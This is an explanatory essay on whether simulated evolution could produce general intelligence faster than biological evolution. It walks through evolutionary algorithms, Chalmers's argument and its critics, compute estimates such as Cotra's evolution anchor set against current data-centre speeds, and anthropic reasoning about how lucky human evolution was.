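# Could simulated evolution produce general intelligence faster than biological evolution did?

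## What simulated evolution is and why it might produce general intelligence

Simulated evolution is a computer process that repeatedly copies, varies and selects candidate programs or agents. Biological evolution does much the same with living things. It took more than half a billion years to get from the first nervous systems to humans, and it was not directed at producing intelligence. Some philosophers and AI researchers have wondered whether a computer could produce general intelligence faster if a person chose what to select for. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at about human level or above.

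Studying evolution could help forecasters estimate how long it would take to create general intelligence. Biological evolution produced general intelligence with no intelligence to start from. Estimating how much work that took, and how much of it a computer would have to repeat, would give a rough upper limit on the computation needed. Dividing that limit by the speed of available computers would turn it into a time. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI forecasting, notes in the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that the date matters a good deal because AI by 2100 would bear on climate change, while AI by the year 3000 is mostly of theoretical interest.

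The idea is about as old as AI research. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that sixty programmers working for fifty years might write a program that could pass for a person in conversation. As a quicker method, he suggested writing a simple "child machine", teaching it, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. Turing hoped this would be faster than evolution because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it instead of relying on random mutation. Atmar (2002), in *Speculation on the evolution of intelligence*, went further and suggested that simulating evolution might be the only practical path to machine intelligence.

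### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Evolution needs variation (individuals differ), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents) and selection (some individuals leave more offspring than others, because of how they differ). None of this requires DNA. Computer scientists have used the same ingredients for decades in evolutionary algorithms, whose general form Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, describe. The loop goes like this:

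1. Create a population of candidates, usually at random. Each candidate has a description, such as a string of digits, that plays the part of its genes.
2. Evaluate every candidate with a fitness function, the rule that scores candidates and so decides which ones leave copies.
3. Select the parents of the next generation, favouring high scores.
4. Produce offspring by recombination, which joins parts of two parents' descriptions, and by mutation, which changes a description at random.
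5. Decide which parents and offspring go forward, and repeat from step 2 until the scores are good enough or the time runs out.

Suppose the candidates are strings of six binary digits and the fitness function counts the ones. A starting population of four might be 110100, 001011, 100000 and 000100, which score 3, 3, 1 and 1, an average of 2. The best two become parents. Recombination cuts both after the third digit and swaps the ends, which gives 110011 (score 4) and 001100 (score 2). Mutation then flips one random digit in each offspring, perhaps the third digit of 110011, making 111011 (score 5), and the fourth digit of 001100, making 001000 (score 1). The two parents and two offspring form the new population, with scores of 3, 3, 5 and 1. The average has risen from 2 to 3 and the best score from 3 to 5, even though one of the two mutations lowered its string's score. If a later mutation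 happened to flip the fourth digit of 111011, the result would be 111111, which has the maximum score of 6.

The programmer only had to supply a rule for scoring attempts, not the answer 111111. This makes simulated evolution attractive to people who want to create general intelligence but don't know how to design it. They could replace the six digits with a description of an artificial neural network, and score it with tests of learning and problem-solving instead of by counting ones. The rest of the algorithm could stay nearly the same. According to Eiben and Smith, only the fitness function and the step that turns a description into a working candidate depend on the problem, and researchers already use such algorithms to shape both the structure and the parameters of neural networks.

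The computation needed for step 2 varies enormously. Counting six digits takes almost none, whereas scoring an intelligent agent may require simulating how its brain develops, learns and thinks.

Evolutionary algorithms have a respectable record in engineering. One of them designed an antenna that flew on NASA's ST5 spacecraft, and along the way it produced many odd shapes that human experts would have been unlikely to try. But an antenna is much simpler than a mind, and Eiben and Smith caution that being able to apply an evolutionary algorithm to a problem doesn't guarantee that the search will be effective or efficient.

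### Natural and artificial selection

Natural selection favors whatever traits help an organism leave more descendants. In artificial selection, a person chooses which traits to favor. Breeders of plants and animals have long done this, but they could only choose which individuals survived or mated. On a computer, the experimenter also controls the form of the genes and how they mutate and recombine.

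Evolution simulated on a computer can work by natural rather than artificial selection. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), a study by Joseph Bejjani, Aaron Walsman and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute, agents with small neural networks for brains live on a grid, where they have to find food and water, avoid hazards and reproduce. They receive no score or reward, and nobody selects them for intelligence. The agents change only through random mutations to the network that offspring inherit from their parent. One of these worlds had 1,024 by 1,024 cells and 10,000 agents, as John (2026) reports in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*. In some worlds, agents with an internal compass evolved long trips between the sea and the land to collect what they needed. Such behaviour appeared more reliably in large worlds than in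 small ones, where an early accident could wipe it out.

The distinction matters because of a dispute in 2009. The philosopher David Chalmers was giving talks in which he proposed simulated evolution as the most likely route to AI beyond the human level. *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood, 2009) quotes him as saying it was "where my money is". Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher of science, heard Chalmers speak in New York and harshly criticized the talk, complaining among other things that Chalmers had made "a blurred and confused mix" of natural selection, artificial selection, physical evolution and virtual evolution.

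Most of the confusion clears up once we separate whether selection is natural or artificial from whether the population is physical or virtual. Wild animals evolve physically under natural selection, and farm animals evolve physically under artificial selection. The Kempner agents evolve virtually under natural selection. Chalmers was proposing virtual evolution under artificial selection, as reports of his talk at that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, make fairly clear. According to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), he proposed placing programs in a simulated environment and "selecting the smartest bots". According to The New Atlantis (2009), people would monitor the new intelligences and terminate undesirable ones.

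The complaint is still partly right, because all the evidence that selection can produce human intelligence comes from natural selection in the physical world, and the proposal is to use artificial selection in a virtual one. Turing made the same switch without comment when he listed "natural selection" as the counterpart of the "judgment of the experimenter". Artificial selection may well work better, since a designer can reward intelligence directly, while natural selection favored it only when it helped an animal leave descendants. But the designer has to write a fitness function, which nobody had to do for natural selection, and it has to be a test that candidates cannot pass without being intelligent. So the success of natural selection does not by itself show that artificial selection would succeed, and anyone who relies on it needs to explain what the test and the environment would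 be.

Pigliucci also argued that computers already far exceeded human brains in power and speed without being intelligent, so power and speed could not be what they lacked. This objection does not apply to simulated evolution, which uses computing power to search for intelligent systems and does not assume that computing power is itself intelligence.

### From human evolution to artificial intelligence

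Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the reasoning into the form of a short argument:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did that, then human beings can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, and "before long" means within centuries, which is more cautious than most forecasts of the time. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

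The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which Chalmers supports by pointing out that evolution had no intelligence or foresight. If evolution could still produce human-level intelligence, people, who can think ahead, should in principle be able to do it much faster.

Chalmers lists several possible objections to the argument. Evolution may have had supernatural help, involved a non-mechanical process, needed a history too complex for anyone to reproduce, or needed an enormous amount of luck. In response, he adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so premise 1 becomes the claim that evolution produced human-level intelligence in that way. Anyone who believes in supernatural help, non-mechanical processes or extraordinary luck now has to reject premise 1, and premise 2 becomes easier to accept. The change doesn't address the complexity objection, because evolution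 could have been entirely mechanical and still too long and intricate to imitate.

Chalmers answered that objection in *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to his critics. He argued that simulated evolution only has to resemble the history of life in producing an intelligent system, and may do so by a quite different route. He admitted that he had no knockdown argument that the necessary complexity is within reach, but said he would be surprised if it were not. Because of this worry and the possibility that human evolution was a fluke, he gave the evolutionary argument "a secondary role", behind the argument that people will one day be able to simulate a human brain in detail. This does not much weaken his 2009 bet, which was about how to get beyond human intelligence, because copying a brain more exactly does not make it more intelligent.

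His argument leaves open whether people would produce AI by evolving it or, encouraged by evolution's success, by building it some other way. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) treat these as two separate arguments. Both assume that evolution produced human intelligence and that, if it did, producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. This means roughly that a smooth path of small improvements leads to human intelligence, with no extraordinary luck needed.

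The *argument from problem difficulty* continues that if the task was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers, who will probably complete it before too long by whatever method. Shulman and Bostrom quote an argument of this kind from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compares the task with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and people then built aeroplanes without using evolution. The weak point is the step from evolution to engineers, which relies on an optimism about human ingenuity that needs separate support. With enough of that optimism, the evolutionary premises are unnecessary, because one would expect engineers to succeed even at problems that blind evolution could not solve.

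The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* relies on evolution's own method. Its extra premise is that people will before long have computers fast enough to recreate, on a human timescale, as much cumulative optimization as natural selection performed in humanity's past. If so, they will be able to get comparable results, including human-level intelligence, by running evolutionary algorithms. The argument therefore depends on a quantity that one can at least try to estimate, rather than on a judgement about how clever engineers are. It is also easier to test in isolation, because an AI built by some other method would bear out the conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty but would not affect the argument from evolutionary algorithms.

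The argument from evolutionary algorithms is the one that matters for the question of speed. Shulman and Bostrom thought that its extra premise failed for any straightforward replay of evolution, because the computation required was far out of reach. They thought the argument therefore depended on how much computation a clever designer could save.

### The proposal in its strongest form

A defender should therefore drop the idea of replaying natural history. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that the best environment for evolving intelligence would be quite unlike the one our ancestors lived in. In the strongest version of the proposal, a designer builds a simulator whose fitness function measures only general intelligence. The designer watches for dead ends and steers the population out of them, for instance by setting tests that get harder in small steps. Agents can be tested soon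 after they are created, instead of after years of growing up. They don't need to digest food, fight off infections or keep warm, so no selection goes toward improving those abilities.

A simple formula shows how the parts fit together. Write N for the number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer) that it would take to match the work of nervous systems over evolutionary history, S for the factor by which the designer can cut it, E for the FLOP that one run spends on simulating the environment, L for the number of runs it takes on average to get one success, and R for the speed of the computer in FLOP per second. The time to success is then roughly

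T = L × (N / S + E) / R

If simulating the environment takes little compute, making the search a thousand times more efficient gains nothing when only one run in a thousand succeeds. If the environment takes a lot of compute, making the agents more efficient helps little once N / S has fallen below E. A run of a hundred million years would still be faster than biological evolution, but for a forecast, T has to be years or decades.

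Judging the proposal therefore takes several estimates, best made in this order:

1. How much computation did nervous systems perform on the way to human intelligence?
2. How far does the fact that human beings exist show that evolution would usually get there, given that nobody would be around to ask if it had not?
3. How much could a designer save by selecting only for general intelligence and avoiding dead ends?
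4. How much more could the designer save by leaving out maturation and the body, and would the agents lose something they need?
5. What would it cost to simulate an environment that rewards general intelligence and not some narrower skill?
6. Would abilities that evolved in such an environment be of any use to people outside it?
7. How does the whole undertaking compare with training on human data, the method behind today's general AI systems?

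## Counting the computation behind biological evolution

### Four meanings of "faster"

"Faster" could mean that simulated evolution takes fewer years, fewer generations, fewer evaluations of individual candidates, or less computation than biological evolution did. A run can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

The answer in years that forecasters want depends on the computer. The same program finishes ten times sooner on a computer that is ten times as fast, even though the search itself is no better. The number of generations can be reduced by using a larger population. Suppose a population of 1,000 needs 500 generations to solve a problem, and a population of 100,000 needs only 50. The larger population uses fewer generations but needs five million evaluations instead of half a million.

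Counting evaluations seems fairer. For nature, Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the AI researcher Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed on Earth. But some creatures take far more computation to evaluate than others. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, assumed in a 2020 draft report that a computer would need about 10^4 FLOP/s to match the nervous system of a nematode (a tiny worm) and about 10^15 FLOP/s to match a human brain. At those rates, a nematode that lives for three weeks performs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP and a person performs about 10^24 by the age of thirty, so raising one humanlike candidate to that age would take as much computation as fifty trillion worm lives.

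In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the roboticist Alan Winfield calculates the energy needed to evolve a creature by multiplying the number of generations, the population size and the energy needed to simulate and test one individual. Computation can be calculated the same way. Winfield guessed that simulating and testing one candidate with a brain as complex as a human's would take 10^17 joules. He multiplied this by a million, a factor he called very optimistic, to cover the generations, the population, other species evolving alongside and failed runs. The result was 10^23 joules, or about 200 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate. But nobody knows whether a million is close to right. An estimate based on biological evolution can replace that guess with quantities that biologists have at least roughly measured, such as the number of insects in the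 world.

Computation is therefore the most useful common measure. It combines the number of generations, the population size and the work each test requires into one number, and dividing that number by a computer's speed gives the running time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives two further reasons in a summary of Cotra's report. Computation is easier to measure than data or the quality of algorithms, and a shortage of it has often held AI back. Many successful methods were decades old before computers became fast enough to make them competitive.

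In this section, a brain's computation means the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a computer would need to do the same job. That number depends heavily on how closely the computer has to imitate the brain. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, note that estimates for the human brain run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. They call the conversion "very weird" and doubt that FLOP are a natural unit for what evolution did. That doubt applies to every estimate below. The estimates are useful for judging whether the proposal is within reach or far beyond it, and for little else.

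### Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons

Shulman and Bostrom first had to decide which creatures to count. About 5 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single-celled organisms) are alive today, compared with 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people, so most of evolution's trials took place in creatures without a nervous system. Many of those trials went into developing things that a programmer wouldn't need to evolve, such as the molecules that supply a cell with energy. If the important discoveries lie in the structure of nervous systems, as the AI researcher Shane Legg had suggested, the count can start less than a billion years ago.

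Baum partly disagreed. He argued that the way genomes are organised, which predates nervous systems, gave evolution a valuable way to represent designs. If he is right, a simulation that starts with nervous systems will match nature only if its programmer supplies a genetic code about as good as the one nature had by then.

Shulman and Bostrom then counted neurons instead of animals, because simulating brains would probably make up most of the cost of testing candidates. Their estimate has four steps:

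1. Give each of the 10^19 insects 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has. That makes 10^24. This is probably too high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand.
2. Multiply by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals, which makes 10^25. People hardly affect the total. Before farming there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with under 10^11 neurons each.
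3. Multiply by the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron.
4. Multiply by 10^9, so that a billion years of evolution fits into one year of computing.

The table shows that the third step is by far the least certain. The last column multiplies the required speed by the number of seconds in a year, roughly 3 × 10^7, to give the total computation, which does not depend on the choice to finish in one year.

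| How the computer models neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s needed to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Single neurons, very simply | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Single neurons with realistic electrical behaviour (the Hodgkin-Huxley model) | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Single neurons divided into many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

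Shulman and Bostrom give the range of required speeds as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, but only the upper end follows from their inputs. Simulating 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each, a billion times faster than nature, would require 10^34 FLOP/s. The lower end would be 10^31 only if each neuron required a thousandth of a FLOP/s, a thousand times less than in the least demanding model they mention. The range should therefore be 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s.

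The correction supports Shulman and Bostrom's claim that even a century of progress at the pace of the time would not be enough. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. A century at that pace adds fifteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which gives 10^31 FLOP/s. That would just reach the low end of their estimate as printed, but it is a factor of a thousand short of the corrected low end.

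The low end of this ten-order-of-magnitude range matters most for this proposal. Someone who wants to evolve intelligence only needs to give candidates brains that can do work comparable to that of biological brains, without reproducing the electrical behaviour of every neuron that has ever lived. Nobody has shown that 1 FLOP/s per neuron is enough for that, but an engineer would surely start with the models that need the least computation and would have no reason to use the most detailed ones unless those failed.

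### The evolution anchor

In a draft report, Cotra tried to forecast when people would be able to afford to train an AI system that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made six estimates of the computation required, each based on a fact about biology. The largest is the *evolution anchor*, the computation that all animal brains performed from the first neurons to modern humans. Cotra reasoned that human designs and search methods should be at least about as efficient as natural selection, which would make this total a rough upper bound on the computation needed to create general intelligence.

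Her calculation, which Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes in full, needs only two quantities. The first is time. Nervous systems probably appeared around 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. The second is the amount of computation going on in animal brains at any moment. With about 10^21 nematodes alive, each performing 10^4 FLOP/s, nematodes alone account for 10^25 FLOP/s. So

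10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra chose nematodes after comparing them with people. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than all nematodes combined. But the human population is far larger now than it was for most of human history, while the number of very small animals has probably stayed about the same. She concluded that the "average ancestor" was tiny, performed about as many FLOP/s as a nematode, and lived in a population of about 10^21.

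The word "ancestor" is misleading here, because nearly all the worms in the calculation belong to lineages that did not lead to us. Over the past half billion years our ancestors included fish, early mammals and apes, and their population never reached 10^21. Counting only ancestors would probably give a much smaller number. For example, ten million people before farming, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, would total 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Cotra's rate.

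Still, there is a good reason to count the other lineages, because a search uses computation on the attempts that fail as well as the one that succeeds, and whoever runs it does not know in advance which will succeed. The computation of worms and insects belongs in the total if they were in effect other attempts at building a good nervous system. But if they were never likely to lead to anything like human intelligence, a designer could leave most of them out, and 10^41 is too high. The larger count is the safer upper bound.

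Cotra's total is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10^41 FLOP, but this is partly a coincidence, because the two calculations reach the same 10^25 FLOP/s from different assumptions. The remaining factor of three comes from the length of time. A nematode of the best-studied species has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, at roughly 33 FLOP/s each. Shulman and Bostrom assume thirty times as many neurons and, at the low end, a thirtieth of the computation per neuron. Combining their neuron count with Cotra's FLOP/s per neuron would give a total of about 10^43 FLOP.

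The number of nematodes is uncertain too. Sempere quotes Cotra's range of 10^20 to 10^22, which alone could move the answer by a factor of ten in either direction. Cotra warned when she released the draft that its numbers were "very much in flux", and she gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10% in her forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* has since revisited that forecast.

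Sempere accepts the neuron count for the sake of argument but objects that it leaves out the environment the neurons respond to. The formula for the time to success has a separate term, E, for the computation needed to simulate that environment.

Ahuja and Schmidt compare the 10^41 FLOP with the estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model of 2023. On Cotra's figures, the world's animals performed as much computation every two seconds as GPT-4's training took.

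### Estimates from energy

Another way to estimate the total is from the energy available to living things, which limits how much they can have computed. Scientists know how much sunlight the Earth absorbs much better than they know how many worms have ever lived.

The forecaster Ege Erdil made the first such estimate of the evolution anchor, which Ahuja and Schmidt describe. He used Landauer's principle, a result in physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

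minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvin (not the running time), and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space, the minimum is 3 × 10^-23 joules. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough for about 10^47 erasures. Erdil then made four reductions:

- Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
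- Real physical systems fall four or five orders of magnitude short of the Landauer limit.
- Most of the energy plays no part in evolution, which removes another two or three orders.
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3, which removes two more.

This leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt use Landauer's principle to calculate their own upper bound of 6 × 10^46 FLOP and best guess of 6 × 10^41 FLOP.

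They thought the Landauer limit gave far too high an estimate, because animals compute nowhere near as efficiently as physics permits. They instead estimated how many FLOP the Earth's energy could have powered at the efficiency of a human. Using only the energy that the brain consumes, they got an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP. Using all the food that a person eats, they got 2 × 10^40. They call these upper bounds because most sunlight never reaches an animal, so the average joule must have produced less computation than a joule does in a person. Their best guesses are much lower, at about 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37.

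The two upper bounds fall just below Cotra's 10^41, but this agreement is weak evidence for that figure. The bounds do not follow from the figures in their description. A billion years at 4 × 10^24 joules a year is 4 × 10^33 joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Multiplying the two gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times the published bound. The published figures must therefore include a further large reduction or a mistake. The method is also not independent of Cotra's, since both rely on a guess about how many FLOP/s a brain performs.

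Another difficulty is that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself did, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, so the energy nature used is not an upper limit on what a simulation would need. In Winfield's example, simulating a nematode's nervous system on a computer takes about 9 joules an hour, some 2,000 times what the living worm uses.

### How long a present-day data centre would take

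Recall the formula for the time to success:

T = L × (N / S + E) / R

If the designer saves no computation (S = 1), the environment takes none (E = 0) and the first run succeeds (L = 1), the baseline total is the evolution anchor, N = 10^41 FLOP. If the environment took as much computation as the agents, the total would double.

The remaining quantity is R, the speed of the computer. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes one of the world's largest AI data centres, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee. In August 2026 it had the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as a standard unit. It cost an estimated $35.8 billion, and its computers could draw 946 megawatts. It could perform 2.2 × 10^21 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or about half as many on the more precise 16-bit numbers. By November Epoch AI (2026) had raised its estimate to 1.5 million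 H100s. R is therefore roughly 10^21 FLOP/s. This figure is somewhat high, because chips rarely reach their full speed and a data centre doesn't necessarily devote itself to a single task (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

One of the best machines available, running at 10^21 FLOP/s, would take 10^20 seconds, or about 3 trillion years, to perform the 10^41 FLOP needed for a straightforward replay of evolution. That is more than 200 times the age of the universe and about 5,000 times as long as evolution took.

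Even a huge data centre computes more slowly than nature did with worms, because an enormous number of brains were working at once. On Cotra's figures, these brains together performed 10^25 FLOP/s, as much as 10,000 data centres of this size.

Even if all the world's AI chips ran only this computation at full speed, they would need about 200 billion years to finish it. This estimate uses the total for January 2026, which matched about 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Colossus 2 uses about 10^-12 joules per FLOP. At that rate, the whole computation would take about 10^29 joules however many sites shared it, which is nearly 200 million years of human energy use at the 2010 rate.

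For the data centre to match nature's 600 million years, a designer would have to cut the computation by a factor S of about 5,000, or nearly four orders of magnitude. Finishing in ten years would require an S of about 3 × 10^11, or 11.5 orders of magnitude. The table gives the corresponding figures for the other estimates of N.

| Estimate of N | FLOP | Years at 10^21 FLOP/s | Orders of magnitude to save to finish in ten years |
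|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, lower best guess | 2 × 10^37 | 600 million | 8 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, higher upper bound (brain energy) | 6 × 10^40 | 2 trillion | 11 |
| Cotra | 10^41 | 3 trillion | 11.5 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected low end | 3 × 10^41 | 10 trillion | 12 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple single neurons | 3 × 10^44 | 10^16 | 15 |
| Erdil, from the Landauer limit | 10^45 | 3 × 10^16 | 15.5 |
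| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 4 × 10^51 | 10^23 | 22 |

On the most favourable estimate, the data centre could simulate evolution as fast as it happened in nature without reducing the computation required. Finishing in ten years would still require reducing it by about eight orders of magnitude. On every estimate, replaying evolution without such a reduction would take longer than a human lifetime.

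### Whether faster hardware could close the gap

Simulating evolution may become feasible simply because computers keep getting faster. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of the leading individual AI supercomputers grew at about the same rate, doubling every nine months in their data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025.

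At that rate, speed grows tenfold every two and a half years. A single site would take about 9 years to match nature's pace, and about 29 years, until the mid-2050s, to become fast enough to run 10^41 FLOP in a decade. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has recently grown even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, which would cut the 29 years to about 22. Shulman and Bostrom did not foresee growth like this. The fastest machines have gone from 10^16 to 10^21 FLOP/s in fourteen years, although this comparison overstates the gain because the newer machines use less precise arithmetic.

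Such growth is very unlikely to last 29 years, because most of it comes from building bigger machines. Pilz and colleagues found that hardware cost and power use both doubled every year. In March 2025 the leading system used 300 megawatts and had cost $7 billion. Colossus 2 draws three times as much power and cost five times as much. If power and cost doubled every year for another 29 years, one site would need about 5 × 10^17 watts, roughly four times the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and would cost more than 100,000 times the world's annual economic output.

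There are signs of strain well before that point. Growth in the computing power of new chips has fallen from about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, though it is not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that the investment spending of five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the end of 2026. The largest site planned for 2028 would draw about 2,260 megawatts, according to Epoch AI, against 1,040 for the largest in November 2026, which is slower than doubling every year.

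If spending stopped rising, computing speed would grow only as fast as chips' performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, gaining 11.5 orders of magnitude would take 66 years. It would take 52 years at 66% and 86 years at 36%.

Even this assumes that chips can keep improving for that long, and physics suggests that chips of the present kind can't. At room temperature the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit. If a FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, as Erdil assumed, it must use at least 3 × 10^-19 to 3 × 10^-18 joules. Colossus 2 uses about 10^-12 joules per FLOP, so energy efficiency can improve by at most about six orders of magnitude. A machine at this limit that finished in ten years would still need roughly 6 to 60 times the power that all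 of humanity used in 2010. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle get below the limit, but nobody has built a large computer that works this way.

Cotra's forecast had similar ceilings. According to Epoch AI's summary, she expected the price of computation to level off after falling by six orders of magnitude, and assumed that nobody would spend more than 1% of the largest country's GDP on training one system. For the United States, that is about $300 billion, or roughly eight times the cost of Colossus 2. Cheaper computation and higher spending would add at most about seven orders of magnitude to the speed of today's largest sites, and probably less, since part of the fall in price has happened since 2020. Completing a run in ten years would therefore require making the search itself at least four or five orders of magnitude more efficient, or 11.5 orders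 of magnitude more efficient on today's hardware.

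## Allowing for luck in the evolution of human intelligence

The running times above assume that L, the average number of runs per success, is 1. Evolution on Earth succeeded on the only attempt we know of, but this doesn't show that L is close to 1, because we would see the same success if L were enormous.

Shulman and Bostrom contrast the "non-hard" case, in which most planets with life reach human-level intelligence, with a case in which workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 does. Either way, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced it.

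This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain observers. Shulman illustrates it by comparing intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, so finding it in bats and dolphins is good evidence that it isn't that hard. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because a planet without intelligence has no observers to notice that it is missing.

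### Two ways to reason from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence alone is evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading views with a story. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows these rules, and you see that the number on your door is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

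According to the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, meaning the group you count yourself among. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are. The probability of heads is therefore

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101

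The *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA) adds that, since you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before you learn your room number you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning that your room number is low then favours heads by a hundred to one. The two factors cancel, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

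In the case of evolution, planets correspond to the rooms. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, every member lives on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, whether such planets are common or rare. Someone who uses SSA therefore learns nothing about L from the fact that we evolved, and needs other evidence.

Under SIA, easy evolution of intelligence becomes about 10^1000 times as probable relative to hard evolution, because it would produce about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable as easy evolution, someone who uses SIA should be willing to risk ten billion dollars to win one cent by betting on easy evolution.

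SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution, because we evolved late in our planet's life and see no aliens. Few observers would have that experience if intelligence arose quickly everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. That rules out an L of 10^1000, but not an L in the thousands.

Many people find this too strong a conclusion to draw from almost no evidence. SIA has other implications that are hard to accept. Under SIA, anyone who starts with even a tiny probability that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us must end up certain that it does. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) adds that SIA would make it hard to refute a theory on which every planet has a colossal number of copies on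 "other planes". The paper sets SIA aside for such reasons, but acknowledges that SIA would greatly weaken its argument that intelligent life is rare.

SIA has serious defenders too. One motive for it, which Shulman mentions, is collective betting. If everyone in the coin story bets on tails before learning their room number, a thousand people win when they are right and only ten lose when they are wrong. But if a forecaster relied on SIA alone, the whole estimate of L would depend on an unsettled question in philosophy, so it is worth seeing what the biological evidence supports without it.

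### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that we will find human intelligence, and whatever it required, among our own ancestors, but not that we will find anything similar in other branches of the tree of life. Biologists call the independent appearance of the same ability in separate lineages *convergent evolution*, and Shulman and Bostrom treat it as some of the best evidence available.

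The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved large central nervous systems, with more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have, and they can remember, communicate visually and use tools. Corvids, the family of crows and ravens, separated from our line about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated about 100 million years ago, use tools and seem comparable to the non-human great apes in several respects.

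According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, a second independent instance of a transition rules out the possibility that the transition is exceptionally unlikely. If an innovation has a constant chance of appearing and takes β years on average, the chance that it appears in a given lineage within t years is 1 − e^(−t/β). If getting from the wormlike ancestor to octopus-level intelligence took 560 billion years on average, the octopus line had about one chance in a thousand of getting there in 560 million. If the average were a trillion times longer still, the chance would be negligible.

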